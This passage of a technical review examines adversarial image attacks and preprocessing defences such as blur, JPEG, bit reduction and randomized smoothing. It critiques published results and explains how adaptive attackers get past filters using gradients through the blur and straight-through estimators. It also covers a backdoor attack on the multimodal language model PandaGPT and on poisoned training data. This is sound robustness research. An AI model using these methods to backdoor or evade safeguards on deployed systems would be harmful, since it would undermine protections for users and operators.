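EfficientNetB0's results are the least reliable. Its PSNR was 4.56 decibels at every budget, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 150 grey levels between the original and attacked images. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and exclude its PSNR from their analysis of image quality, but they keep its recovery rates. If the attacked images themselves had the wrong scale, the network would have received almost no usable picture, so the attack would succeed at every budget and no filter would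 help. The reported results are consistent with this, since the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images at every budget and no filter recovered more than 0.6%.

The transfer results are also hard to explain. Mukta and colleagues report that images made to fool ResNet50 fooled MobileNetV2 every time, and vice versa, at every budget. Yet at ε = 0.001, the attacks fooled only 94% and 91% of images on the networks they were computed for. Attacks are usually less effective on other networks. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained a perturbation that fooled ResNet152 on 79.5% of images but VGG16 on only 31.9%. One possible cause of a 100% transfer rate is feeding images in one network's pixel format to the other without converting them.

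The difference between ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 may still be real. Their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for the blur with σ = 2 (25% to 33% and 14% to 21%), but they do for JPEG compression and for a blur followed by JPEG.

Low recovery may also reflect errors that the blur itself causes, rather than a surviving perturbation. On clean images that EfficientNetB0 had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 91.8% with σ = 0.5, 74.0% with σ = 1 and 63.2% with σ = 2. If σ = 2 affects ResNet50 similarly, even removing the perturbation completely would recover only about 63% of images, so 63% is a fairer comparison for ResNet50's 29% than 100%.

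### A condition for recovery

The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows why recovery can vary so much. Let m be the clean image's score in favour of the correct class and a the amount by which the attack lowers that score. If the blur preserves a share s of the clean score and a share r of the attack's effect, the answer is correct when

s · m > r · a, or r/s < m/a

In the example, the clean score is 1 and an attack with ε = 8/255 lowers it by 3.14, so r/s must be below 0.32. This means the blur has to weaken the attack about three times as much as the evidence for the correct class. The limit on r/s is 0.85 for ε = 3/255 and 0.16 for ε = 16/255. If an attack stops just past the boundary, a is barely larger than m, and the blur succeeds as long as it weakens the attack slightly more than the evidence. Real networks aren't linear, but most experimental results follow this pattern.

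### Attacks that only just succeed

Ahmed and colleagues tested blur on 100 X-rays of bone fractures, using a classifier with ten classes. Their attacks differed greatly in size, measured here as the mean change to a pixel value, in grey levels.

| Attack | Mean change | Correct after blur |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | 0.08 | 97% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.4 | 58% |
| SimBA | 1.9 | 17% |
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 7% |
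| FGSM | 4.5 | 2% |
| Basic iterative method | 4.1 | 1% |

The pixel attack changes very few pixels. SimBA (simple black-box attack) finds its perturbation by querying the model and needs no gradients. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps, much like PGD without the random starting point. Guessing among ten classes is right about 10% of the time, so the last three rows show no useful recovery.

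DeepFool is the exception to the pattern. It approximates the boundaries between classes as flat surfaces and looks for the smallest change that crosses the nearest one, so its images should be about as easy to recover as Carlini-Wagner images. Wang and colleagues found that they were. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Gaussian smoothing with a kernel size of 5 raised accuracy under DeepFool from 3.3% to 88.3% on Inception v3 and from 1.1% to 88.7% on ResNet50. Under iterative FGSM, it raised accuracy from below 1% on both models to about 76% and 77%, respectively. The discrepancy may come from Ahmed and colleagues' data, since elsewhere they give DeepFool's mean change as 0.097, or about 25 grey levels instead of 0.3.

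Wang and colleagues' percentages are probably higher than their methods would usually achieve, because they chose the best settings for each filter and their images seem unusually easy. Their best method reached 94.1% on Inception v3 after an attack, whereas Liao and colleagues measured 76.7% for the same network on clean images.

The results for different settings of their adaptive blur fit the condition for recovery. On Inception v3, a setting that treated more of the image as edges, and therefore blurred less, gave 92.0% under DeepFool and 70.5% under iterative FGSM. A setting that blurred more gave 90.4% under DeepFool and 81.9% under iterative FGSM. The extra blur helped against iterative FGSM, which pushes images further into the wrong class, but against DeepFool it mainly removed useful detail.

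These results also contradict Mukta and colleagues' argument that, because FGSM is the weakest attack, a filter that fails against it must fail against every stronger one. Carlini-Wagner is stronger in that it fools a model with a smaller change, but an oblivious version of it is often easier to undo for that reason.

### Budget and blur width

Poursaeed and colleagues measured how recovery changes with σ. They trained a network to produce a perturbation for each image and compared it with iterative FGSM, using a budget of 16 grey levels. The table gives the share of fooled images that the classifier got right again after blurring.

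| Attack | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation from the trained network | 0% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 23.0% |

A second experiment also varied the budget. The attack tried to make a segmentation network assign labels of the attacker's choice to every pixel of a street scene. Without blur, the network gave the attacker's label to 87.0% of pixels at a budget of 5 grey levels, 96.3% at 10 and 98.2% at 20. A blur with σ = 1.25 reduced these shares to 57.1%, 69.6% and 78.8%. With σ = 1, the share at a budget of 10 was 80.0%, about the same as at a budget of 20 with σ = 1.25. In this range, doubling the budget offset about a quarter of a pixel of extra blur.

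The remaining shares probably overstate the attack's effect. Street scenes resemble each other, with the road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so some pixels would match the attacker's labels without any attack.

The 23% for iterative FGSM is far below Belousov and colleagues' 88.6% for PGD, a closely related attack. Their study used a budget less than a fifth as large and a blur with a true spread of 2.2 pixels instead of 1.25 at most, and both differences favour recovery. The two studies also used different networks and images, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed.

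### Coarse patterns and patches

Ahmed and colleagues restricted SimBA to a small set of coarse cosine waves, four in each direction. Blur hardly weakens such waves, which may help explain why only 17% of the images it attacked recovered. SimBA also changed images nearly five times as much on average as Carlini-Wagner did, so coarseness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A visible patch can also depend on fine structure. In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020) trained a 100×100-pixel patch to hide people from the object detector YOLOv3. On the 32 training images, the patch lowered the detector's mean confidence that a person was present from 0.904 to 0.189. A 3×3 Gaussian blur raised it to 0.817 and left confidence on clean images at 0.904. On three other images, the blur raised confidence from 0.297 to 0.937. Adding random noise to the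 patched images didn't help.

McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser had not encouraged neighbouring pixels to resemble each other during training, and the patch seems to have relied on differences between them that a 3×3 average removes. A small perturbation budget does not explain the patch's weakness to blur, because its pixels could take any value from 0 to 255. McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser proposed training later patches with blur. Three test images are too few to show how well the result generalises.

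Ahmed and colleagues found the opposite for object detection, where none of their filters restored the original predictions for even 1% of attacked driving scenes. Their attacks changed the whole image by up to about 25 grey levels and targeted a different detector, DETR. Their test was also stricter, since a driving scene may contain many cars, people and traffic lights, whereas McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser measured confidence in a single class.

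### Architecture and resolution

Architecture can't explain most of the differences between studies. ResNet50 reached 77% to 89% after smoothing in Wang and colleagues' tests but only 29% in Mukta and colleagues' tests. Mukta and colleagues suggest that depthwise-separable networks produce perturbations that are more concentrated and more consistent across channels, but they did not measure this.

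The effect of blur can depend on model size within one architecture. Belousov and colleagues measured image retrieval under SIA after dithering to three levels per channel. Adding the blur barely changed the score of the smallest DINOv2 model, with 21 million parameters, from 72.0% to 71.7%, but it lowered the score of a model with 300 million parameters from 88.9% to 83.2%. They suggest that the larger model already tolerates the dithering pattern, so the blur mostly removes useful structure.

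Mukta and colleagues enlarged Tiny ImageNet pictures from 64 to 224 pixels wide. A blur with σ = 2 on the enlarged image is equivalent to one with σ = 0.57 on the original, so it should remove little of the scene. The attacker can use patterns finer than any detail in the enlarged picture. These conditions should favour blur, which makes the low recovery and the 37-point loss on clean images more surprising.

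### Total variation and image quilting

Gaussian blur was not part of one of the best-known early proposals for cleaning images. Mukta and colleagues say that their six defences follow *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017). Both papers test JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels, but the five transformations in the earlier paper include neither Gaussian blur nor median filtering:

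- cropping and rescaling the image, then averaging the predictions over random crops
- reducing each colour channel to 3 bits, or eight levels
- JPEG compression at quality 75
- total variation minimisation, which looks for a similar image with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels
- image quilting, which rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean images in a database

According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, total variation minimisation and quilting worked best against FGSM, the basic iterative method, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, particularly when the model had also trained on transformed images. Total variation minimisation is slower because it solves an optimisation problem for every image. Quilting lowers accuracy on clean images.

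Ahmed and colleagues found a similar trend. Total variation denoising recovered 83% of Carlini-Wagner images, 22% of FGSM images and 17% of images from the basic iterative method, compared with 58%, 2% and 1% for Gaussian blur. Total variation denoising can smooth small fluctuations while keeping strong edges, so it may preserve more of the evidence for the correct class.

### Filtering to detect attacks

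A defender can also use a filter to detect attacks instead of trying to recover the correct answer. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposes running the model twice, on the original input and on a simplified version, and comparing the outputs. The simplification, or squeezing, reduces the number of colours or smooths the image. If q(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for x, the score is

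‖q(x) − q(T(x))‖₁

The detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's class probabilities before and after smoothing, and it ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a model gives a clean image probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 for three classes, and 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04 after smoothing. The score is 0.08. If smoothing an attacked image changes 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the score is 1.6. The detector rejects any image whose score exceeds a threshold. When it uses several filters, it takes the highest score.

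Filtering can reveal an attack only if it changes the model's output much more for attacked images than for clean ones. Belousov and colleagues' results meet that condition, although they didn't test detection. Under PGD, the model classified no images correctly before the blur and 88.6% correctly afterwards, so its label changed on at least 88.6% of attacked images. On clean images, it got 5.1% of labels wrong before the blur and 9.2% wrong afterwards, so its label changed on at most 14.3% of them.

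*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) recommends squeezing mainly for detection and warns that relying only on the squeezed image's label could give attackers new opportunities. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) cites a detection accuracy of 99.74% against oblivious attacks in the original tests, on a test set split evenly between clean and attacked images. It also shows that adaptive attacks can evade the detector.

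Even without adaptive attacks, such a figure would be less informative in practice, where attacks may be rare. If the detector is wrong on 0.26% of clean images and 0.26% of attacked images, and one image in a thousand is attacked, only about 28% of its alarms are correct.

### When filtering changes clean images more

Mukta and colleagues claim that poor recovery makes compact networks especially suitable for this kind of detection. On EfficientNetB0, their filters lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 45 points but recovered at most 0.6% of attacked images. They treat the gap between the accuracy loss and the recovery rate as the detection signal and report an average of 24.1 points, although the 14 gaps they list average 22.9. Their proposed detector, like feature squeezing, rejects an image if filtering changes the output by more than a threshold.

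If filtering changes clean outputs more than attacked ones, this rule rejects the wrong images. A defender could reverse it and reject images whose output stays the same, but that would also reject many clean images. After the 5×5 median filter, which had the largest gap, EfficientNetB0 kept the correct label for 55.2% of clean images, so a reversed rule based on labels would reject at least that share. With the Gaussian blur at σ = 2, it would reject at least 63.2%.

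The recovery rate also counts only attacked images whose label became correct, so it leaves out those whose label changed from one wrong answer to another. At a recovery rate of 0.4%, anywhere from 0.4% to 100% of attacked images could have changed labels. Mukta and colleagues define the score needed to settle this but report no values for it. Their evidence for the gap comes only from EfficientNetB0, the network with the suspected scaling fault.

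## Blur against attacks that plan for it

An attacker who knows that a defender blurs every image can account for the blur when searching for the perturbation δ. In one test, blurs that had stopped every oblivious attack stopped only about 3% of adaptive ones.

### The gradient through a blur

A matrix K, with one row for each output pixel, can hold all of a blur's weights, so the model receives b = K(x + δ). By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

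∇_δ L(K(x + δ)) = Kᵀ ∇_b L(b)

∇_b L(b) is the model's gradient at the blurred image. Multiplying it by Kᵀ, which is K with its rows and columns swapped, gives the gradient with respect to the original pixels. A Gaussian kernel is symmetric, so a pixel counts as much in its neighbour's average as the neighbour counts in its own. Kᵀ therefore equals K, except perhaps at the image borders, and the attacker's gradient is the model's gradient blurred with the same kernel.

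The oblivious attacker computes the gradient at a sharp image that the model never receives, and uses part of the perturbation budget on fine detail that the blur removes. An attacker who includes the blur K in the gradient calculation avoids both mistakes.

The blur pushes the attacker's search towards coarse patterns, as the frequency response H(ω) from the section on Gaussian blur shows. The blur multiplies each wave in the gradient by H(ω), and multiplies the same wave in δ by H(ω) again before it reaches the model. If the attacker adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, each wave's contribution to the loss is therefore multiplied by H(ω)². With σ = 1, this factor is 0.08 for stripes that repeat every four pixels and 0.86 for stripes that repeat every sixteen. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so these factors don't apply to it exactly, but a blurred gradient changes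 sign less often from one pixel to the next, which also favours coarse patterns.

A fixed blur in front of a network is equivalent to an extra first layer with fixed weights. PGD works on the combined network without modification, and there is no general reason to expect an extra averaging layer to make it robust.

### An example with eight pixels

A smaller version of the linear cat-and-dog classifier looks at a row of eight grey pixels. A positive total again means "cat". Before classifying the row, the defender replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, a blur with a spread of 0.71 pixels. The first and last pixels count as neighbours, so the ends need no special rules.

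| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 100 | 140 | 100 | 60 | 70 | 110 | 110 | 70 |
| Weights (gradient of the total) | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 | 2 | −4 |
| The same gradient after the blur | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Oblivious δ | −8 | +8 | −8 | +8 | −8 | +8 | −8 | +8 |
| Oblivious δ after the blur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
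| Adaptive δ | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Adaptive δ after the blur | −4 | −8 | −8 | −4 | +4 | +8 | +8 | +4 |

The clean image scores 40 without the blur and 30 with it, so the classifier is right in both cases. The attacker has a budget of 8 grey levels and wants a negative total.

An oblivious attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the others. The weights alternate in sign, so δ does too. Without the blur, δ lowers the total by 192, to −152. The blur removes δ completely, so the total stays at 30.

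An adaptive attacker follows the signs of the blurred gradient, which is positive for the first four pixels and negative for the last four. The resulting δ consists of two broad blocks. After the blur, δ still lowers the total by 48, from 30 to −18, so the answer is "dog".

The blur raises the budget needed to change the answer from just over 1.7 levels to just over 5, but the attacker has 8. The adaptive δ would also work without the blur, lowering the total from 40 to −24, so the attacker in this example can plan for a blur without knowing whether the defender uses one.

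### The price of a coarser pattern

In a real network, this strategy works only if the network responds to coarse patterns as well as fine ones. The backdoor study *Checkerboard* replaced a one-pixel checkerboard with blocks of 2×2 pixels, which the network learned less readily. With no blur and 20 altered training images, the one-pixel pattern succeeded on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the coarser one on 33.9%.

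The attack made up for this by altering 100 training images instead of 20 on CIFAR-10, and 650 instead of 520 on IN-100, which has larger images. Against 3×3 blurs with σ = 1 and σ = 2, the coarser pattern then succeeded on 51% to 71% of CIFAR-10 images and 53% to 56% of IN-100 images. The one-pixel pattern had succeeded on almost none of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% to 13% of the IN-100 images. The block size and the number of altered images both increased, so the gain isn't due to coarseness alone.

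Doubling the pattern's height at test time, from 10 to 20 grey levels, recovered most of the rest, raising success on CIFAR-10 to between 98% and 99.8%. Blur forced this attacker to use more poisoned images or a more visible pattern, but 100 altered images are still only 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The experiment also used a pattern chosen in advance, whereas a gradient search can adapt the coarse pattern to each image and model.

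### Three blurs in front of PandaGPT

*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the difference between oblivious and adaptive attacks. The experiments used PandaGPT, a language model that also accepts images and audio. An encoder turns the image into numbers, and a small component called a connector translates these into a form the language model can use. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 32 grey levels and counted as successful if PandaGPT produced a particular phrase.

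The adaptive attacker knew the exact cleaning step and computed gradients through it. The test then saved each attacked image in its original pixel format and cleaned it the same way as the oblivious attacker's images. The caption score is SPICE on unattacked images, which ranges from 0 to 1 and was about 0.185 without cleaning.

| Cleaning step | Caption score | Oblivious success | Adaptive success |
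|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | 0.179 | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1.0 | 0.174 | 0% | 97.5% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1.5 | 0.170 | 0% | 97.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.179 | 0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.182 | 0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.180 | 0% | 82.5% |
| 6 bits per colour channel | 0.178 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 5 bits per colour channel | 0.180 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 4 bits per colour channel | 0.181 | 0% | 99.0% |

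Tripling σ from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced adaptive success by one percentage point and lowered the caption score by 0.009, about 5% of the score without cleaning. The adaptive column gives no reason to prefer any of the three widths, although σ = 1 would look sufficient from the oblivious column alone.

The absolute success rates need some caution because Wang, Bai and colleagues had tampered with the connector to make the phrase easier to reach. Without cleaning, their attack produced the phrase on 99.5% of images, while ordinary PGD against an untampered connector did so on 81.5%. An adaptive attack on an untampered model might therefore do worse than 97%. But both the oblivious and adaptive attacks used the same tampered connector, so tampering can't explain why success rose from 0% to 97.5% at σ = 1. The researchers did not alter the image encoder, which receives the blurred pixels.

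The perturbation budget was also large. A pattern 32 levels high that repeats every sixteen pixels is still 30 levels high after a blur with σ = 1. The defence tests used only one budget, so they don't show how much smaller the perturbation could have been without the blur.

### Cleaning steps that hide the gradient

The chain-rule argument requires a cleaning step with a useful gradient. Blur has an exact one, but rounding doesn't. Rounding to 4 bits per channel leaves 16 levels, 17 grey levels apart, so every whole value from 111 to 127 becomes 119. A small change to a pixel of 119 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. This gives an ordinary PGD attack no direction to move in, and it may fail even though a successful δ exists.

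Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence can seem robust because it hides the gradient from the attacker's software, while the model behind it remains just as easy to fool. Their attack runs the real cleaning step when computing the model's output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which treats a one-level change in the input as a one-level change in the output. This is called a straight-through estimator. The approximation is wrong for any single small change, but over many steps it tends to push values towards the next rounding level in a useful direction.

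Wang, Bai and colleagues used a straight-through estimator against reduced bit depths and a differentiable imitation of JPEG against compression. Attacks using the estimator succeeded about 99% of the time at every bit depth, at least as often as attacks using the exact gradient through the blur. Allowing each pixel to change by up to 32 levels probably helped, since that is enough to cross at least one rounding boundary even at 4 bits. JPEG compression was a somewhat better defense, but the attack still succeeded on 82.5% of images at quality 30. Inaccuracy in the imitation may have lowered that figure.

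A defender might instead combine several imperfect cleaning steps and hope that no perturbation gets through all of them. He, Wei and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, a year before the work on obfuscated gradients. They attacked two defences whose components were designed to complement each other and a third that combined three independently developed methods. An adaptive attacker defeated every component and every combination with little distortion.

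*ATHENA* (2020) extends this idea by training a separate classifier for each of many image transformations and combining their predictions, for example by majority vote. It reports that two or three transformations are rarely enough against every type of attack, but that a larger and more varied collection can cover the weaknesses of its members. However, using many classifiers does not hide anything from an attacker, who can add up all their gradients. Each step of the attack then takes more computation, in proportion to the number of classifiers.

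### The "informed" attacker in the dithering study

Belousov and colleagues report a result that appears to contradict the PandaGPT measurements. They tested their dithering defence, and the blur alone, against an attacker they called "informed". With the blur alone, DINOv2's classification accuracy was 69.7% under the oblivious version of SIA and 67.4% under the informed version. A loss of 2.3 points would make blur a very good defence against an attacker who plans for it.

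The loss was so small because the informed attacker, as described in the method section, did not plan for blur. At each step, the attacker simulated dithering by reducing the image to between 3 and 15 levels per colour channel, either half the time or every time, and used a straight-through estimator for the gradient. When the defender used only a blur, the attack was therefore another oblivious one, since it planned for dithering that the defender did not use.

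The same problem affects the combination of dithering and blur, where accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3% with three levels per channel. Belousov and colleagues conclude that the blur acts as a second line of defence by smoothing whatever survives the attack on the dithering. That is true of this attacker, who did not try to get past the blur. When the defence was dithering to four levels alone, all of which the attacker had modelled, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 45.9%.

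Even against dithering, the informed attack was not very strong. An adaptive attacker should never do worse than an oblivious one. But when the defence used three levels followed by a blur and the attacker also assumed three levels, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 81.0% if the attacker reduced the levels half the time, and to 89.9% if the attacker did so at every step. Reducing the levels at every step also left the undefended DINOv2 with an accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA. Belousov and colleagues attribute this to the constant rounding, which constrains the gradients too much. An attack that barely affects an undefended model can't show that a defended one is robust. The paper reports the worst result over all settings, which keeps the most obvious failures out of the main comparison, but that result may still overstate robustness if all the attacks were weak.

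Attacks in a full adaptive test on DINOv2 might succeed less often than those on PandaGPT, because the budget was 3 grey levels instead of 32 and the blur was wider. The 9×9 kernel with σ = 3 still leaves 67% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 16 pixels and 91% for stripes that repeat every 32, so an attacker with a budget of 3 levels could get 2.7 levels of the broader pattern past the blur. It is unknown how often such patterns would change DINOv2's answer, so 67.4% is best read as a loose upper bound on the blur's robust accuracy.

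### Filters in front of agents that act

When a model controls a machine, a cleaning step has to work on a sequence of images, and a single wrong action can affect everything that follows. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on world models, networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use the predictions to choose actions. They compared JPEG compression, median filtering and additive Gaussian noise on eight simulated control tasks. They did not test Gaussian blur, but median filtering also smooths images locally.

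Their recovery score compares an agent's performance R in three conditions:

recovery = (R with attack and cleaning − R with attack) / (R without attack − R with attack)

A recovery of 0 means that cleaning did not help, 1 means that it restored normal performance, and a negative value means that it made performance worse. The adaptive gap is the average recovery under oblivious attacks minus the average under adaptive ones. Suppose an agent normally scores 900 points and an oblivious attack reduces this to 300. If cleaning raises it to 600, recovery is 0.5. If an adaptive attack reduces the agent to 300 points without cleaning and 360 with it, recovery is 0.1 and the gap is 0.4.

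JPEG and median filtering gave the highest recovery under oblivious attacks, but also had larger gaps than added noise. The gap for noise was small because noise recovered little to begin with, and sometimes had a negative score, so an adaptive attacker had little benefit to remove. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the recovery scores.

Recovery also depended on the task. It was highest for sliding a plate across a table and lowest for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the plate, table and goal remain recognisable after filtering, but that smoothing can obscure the thin pole, whose angle the agent has to judge. The images the agents received were only 64 by 64 pixels, so they had little fine detail to lose. Dreamer-Pro, one of the four agents, had negative recovery overall across four tasks, meaning that cleaning the images added to the attack's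 damage.

The adaptive attacks may not have been as strong as possible. Each multi-step attack took ten steps of one tenth of the maximum perturbation, so a pixel could reach that maximum only if every step moved it in the same direction. Wang, Bai and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps when they compared versions of their attack. More steps might have widened the gaps.

### Attackers who know less

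Defenders can fairly object that many attackers don't have the knowledge these experiments give them. An attacker may not know which model a service uses, whether it blurs images, or what σ it uses. None of the studies above measures how often real attackers know these things, so the objection has to be judged by how much each gap in knowledge would hinder an attacker.

Keeping σ secret probably does not help much. A full Gaussian with a larger σ weakens every wave at least as much as one with a smaller σ. An attacker can therefore plan for a wide blur and expect the pattern to survive a narrower one. This rules out some finer patterns that would have worked against the narrower blur, but that loss matters mainly when the perturbation budget is small.

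An attack that doesn't plan for the blur at all is at a greater disadvantage. SIA, which takes only general precautions against image processing, had a budget of 3 grey levels, and DINOv2 still classified 69.7% of the blurred images correctly. The blur-specific attack on PandaGPT was much more effective, but it had a budget of 32 grey levels, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

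The attacker's access to the model also matters. In the PandaGPT experiments, the attacker had local copies of the public encoder and language model and prepared every image without querying the deployed system. This is realistic for the many services that use published components. If the model is private, the attacker has to compute δ on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the private one.

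The evidence on transfer is mixed. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, attacked networks that estimate distances from a single photograph. A perturbation designed to produce a particular false scene on one network did not produce it on another, but one optimised for several networks at once fooled all of them. Zhang and colleagues had the less demanding goal of making an agent perform badly. On a simple reaching task, perturbations computed on one agent left the other three with about 24% of the maximum score on average, over a range of budgets. Perturbations from another agent left them with about 45%.

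Keeping a model secret can therefore protect it against some targeted attacks. The transfer tests did not include a cleaning step, so they do not measure how much protection a blur would add.

### A larger budget and more computing time

A blur may also be worthwhile if it forces attackers to make larger changes, even if they eventually succeed. Wong and colleagues found evidence of this. They altered images of street scenes, aiming to make every object appear 10% closer or 10% farther away, and then blurred the altered images. With a budget of 0.02, the estimated distances after the blur were still within about 3% of the attacker's target. Without the blur, a budget of 0.002 was enough for the same accuracy. An attack with no effect would have left an error of about 9% or 11%, depending on the direction, so an error of 3% means that roughly 70% of the intended shift remained.

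The blur raised the required budget about tenfold, from half a grey level to about 5 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even the larger budget was hard to notice. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people pairs of images, 20 of which contained a perturbation with that budget, and on average people noticed only one of the 20. The attacker had also ignored the blur when computing the perturbation, and planning for it should reduce the tenfold increase.

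Including the blur in an attack adds negligible computing time. At each step, the attacker runs the blur and the network forwards, then backwards to get the gradient, and the blur takes up a tiny part of the total time. If a cleaning step is not differentiable, someone has to write an approximation of it, which takes more effort, but other attackers can then reuse it.

### Images made for other systems

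Blur works best when an attacker reuses old adversarial images. The attacker may have computed them for an undefended copy of the model, or found them online without knowing how they work. The results for oblivious attacks apply to these images and can be very good. On PandaGPT, a blur with σ = 1 reduced the success rate of such images to 0% and lowered the caption score on unattacked images by about 6%.

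Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common such images are, as the break-even calculation for DINOv2 and PaliGemma showed, and on attackers not changing their methods. If many services adopted the same blur, an attacker would have a good reason to plan for it once and distribute the result. Even old, reused images would then have been made with the blur in mind. In the eight-pixel example, the perturbation computed for the blurred classifier also fooled the unblurred one, so an attacker could send the same image to both kinds of service. This may not always work on real networks, because a perturbation that fools a classifier with blurring may not fool it without. An attacker can target both cases by adding the two losses together during the search.

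## Adding noise, training and generative models

An attacker can plan for a Gaussian blur because it always changes a given image in the same way. Several stronger defences begin by adding random noise, so the attacker can't know exactly what the network will receive. Noise also makes images harder to recognise, and these defences differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Two operations called smoothing

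Many papers call Gaussian blur "Gaussian smoothing", which is easy to confuse with the randomized smoothing that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A blur averages neighbouring pixels, and the network then classifies the result once. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most frequent answer, without averaging any pixels. Its σ is the standard deviation of the noise in pixel values, so σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 64 grey levels.

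Mathematically, both operations are convolutions with a Gaussian. For a class c, let 1_c(x) be 1 if the network assigns x to c, and 0 otherwise. The expected share of votes for c is

P_c(x) = ∫ 1_c(x + ε) φ_σ(ε) dε

where ε is the noise (not the perturbation budget) and φ_σ is its probability density. Since φ_σ is symmetric, this integral is the convolution of 1_c with φ_σ. A blur averages over the two dimensions of the picture, whereas this convolution averages over a space with one dimension for every pixel value, or 150,528 dimensions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It softens the boundary between the images that count as "cat" and those that don't. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the effect as smoothing out jagged regions of that boundary.

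### The certified radius

Because the votes come from a wide neighbourhood around x, a small shift of x can change them only gradually. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the majority answer. Here p_A is the probability of the most frequent class, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.32. In grey levels this is 82, enough to change one pixel value by 82 levels or 100 values by about 8 each.

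The proof uses the classifier that a given perturbation δ would harm most. Adding δ to x shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. If 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28σ from x, so any shift shorter than 1.28σ leaves the correct class with more than half the votes.

For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. The cat-and-dog classifier has 10,000 weights of ±0.01, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives its total a standard deviation of 0.5. The clean total is 1, two standard deviations above zero, so 97.7% of the votes are for "cat" and R = 0.5 × 2 = 1. Spread evenly over all pixels, an L2 norm of 1 is 2.55 grey levels per pixel, the same limit as without smoothing. Smoothing gives a guarantee here but no extra robustness, because the boundary is already flat.

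The defender has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Predicting without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can push images towards a tie to cause abstentions instead of wrong answers.

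The base network must recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it with noise of the same σ. With σ = 0.25, it classified 67% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and 12% of images had a certified radius of 3. The *Overview* also describes work that combined noise with adversarial training and obtained larger certified radii.

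### Noise followed by bilateral filters

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, use noise with much less computation. They make one noisy copy of the image, filter it and classify it once. The noise has a variance of 0.032 (a standard deviation of 0.18, or 46 grey levels). They filter the copy with one 5×5 bilateral filter and then nine 3×3 ones. The distance weights are so broad that they hardly vary within these small windows, so each pixel's new value depends almost entirely on which neighbours have a similar colour.

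Stalder and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 with these steps in place. The preprocessor formed the network's first layer, and the attacks computed gradients through it. The L∞ attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Preprocessor | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack | L∞ attack averaging over noise | Carlini-Wagner |
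|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 43.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 47.2% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 41.8% |

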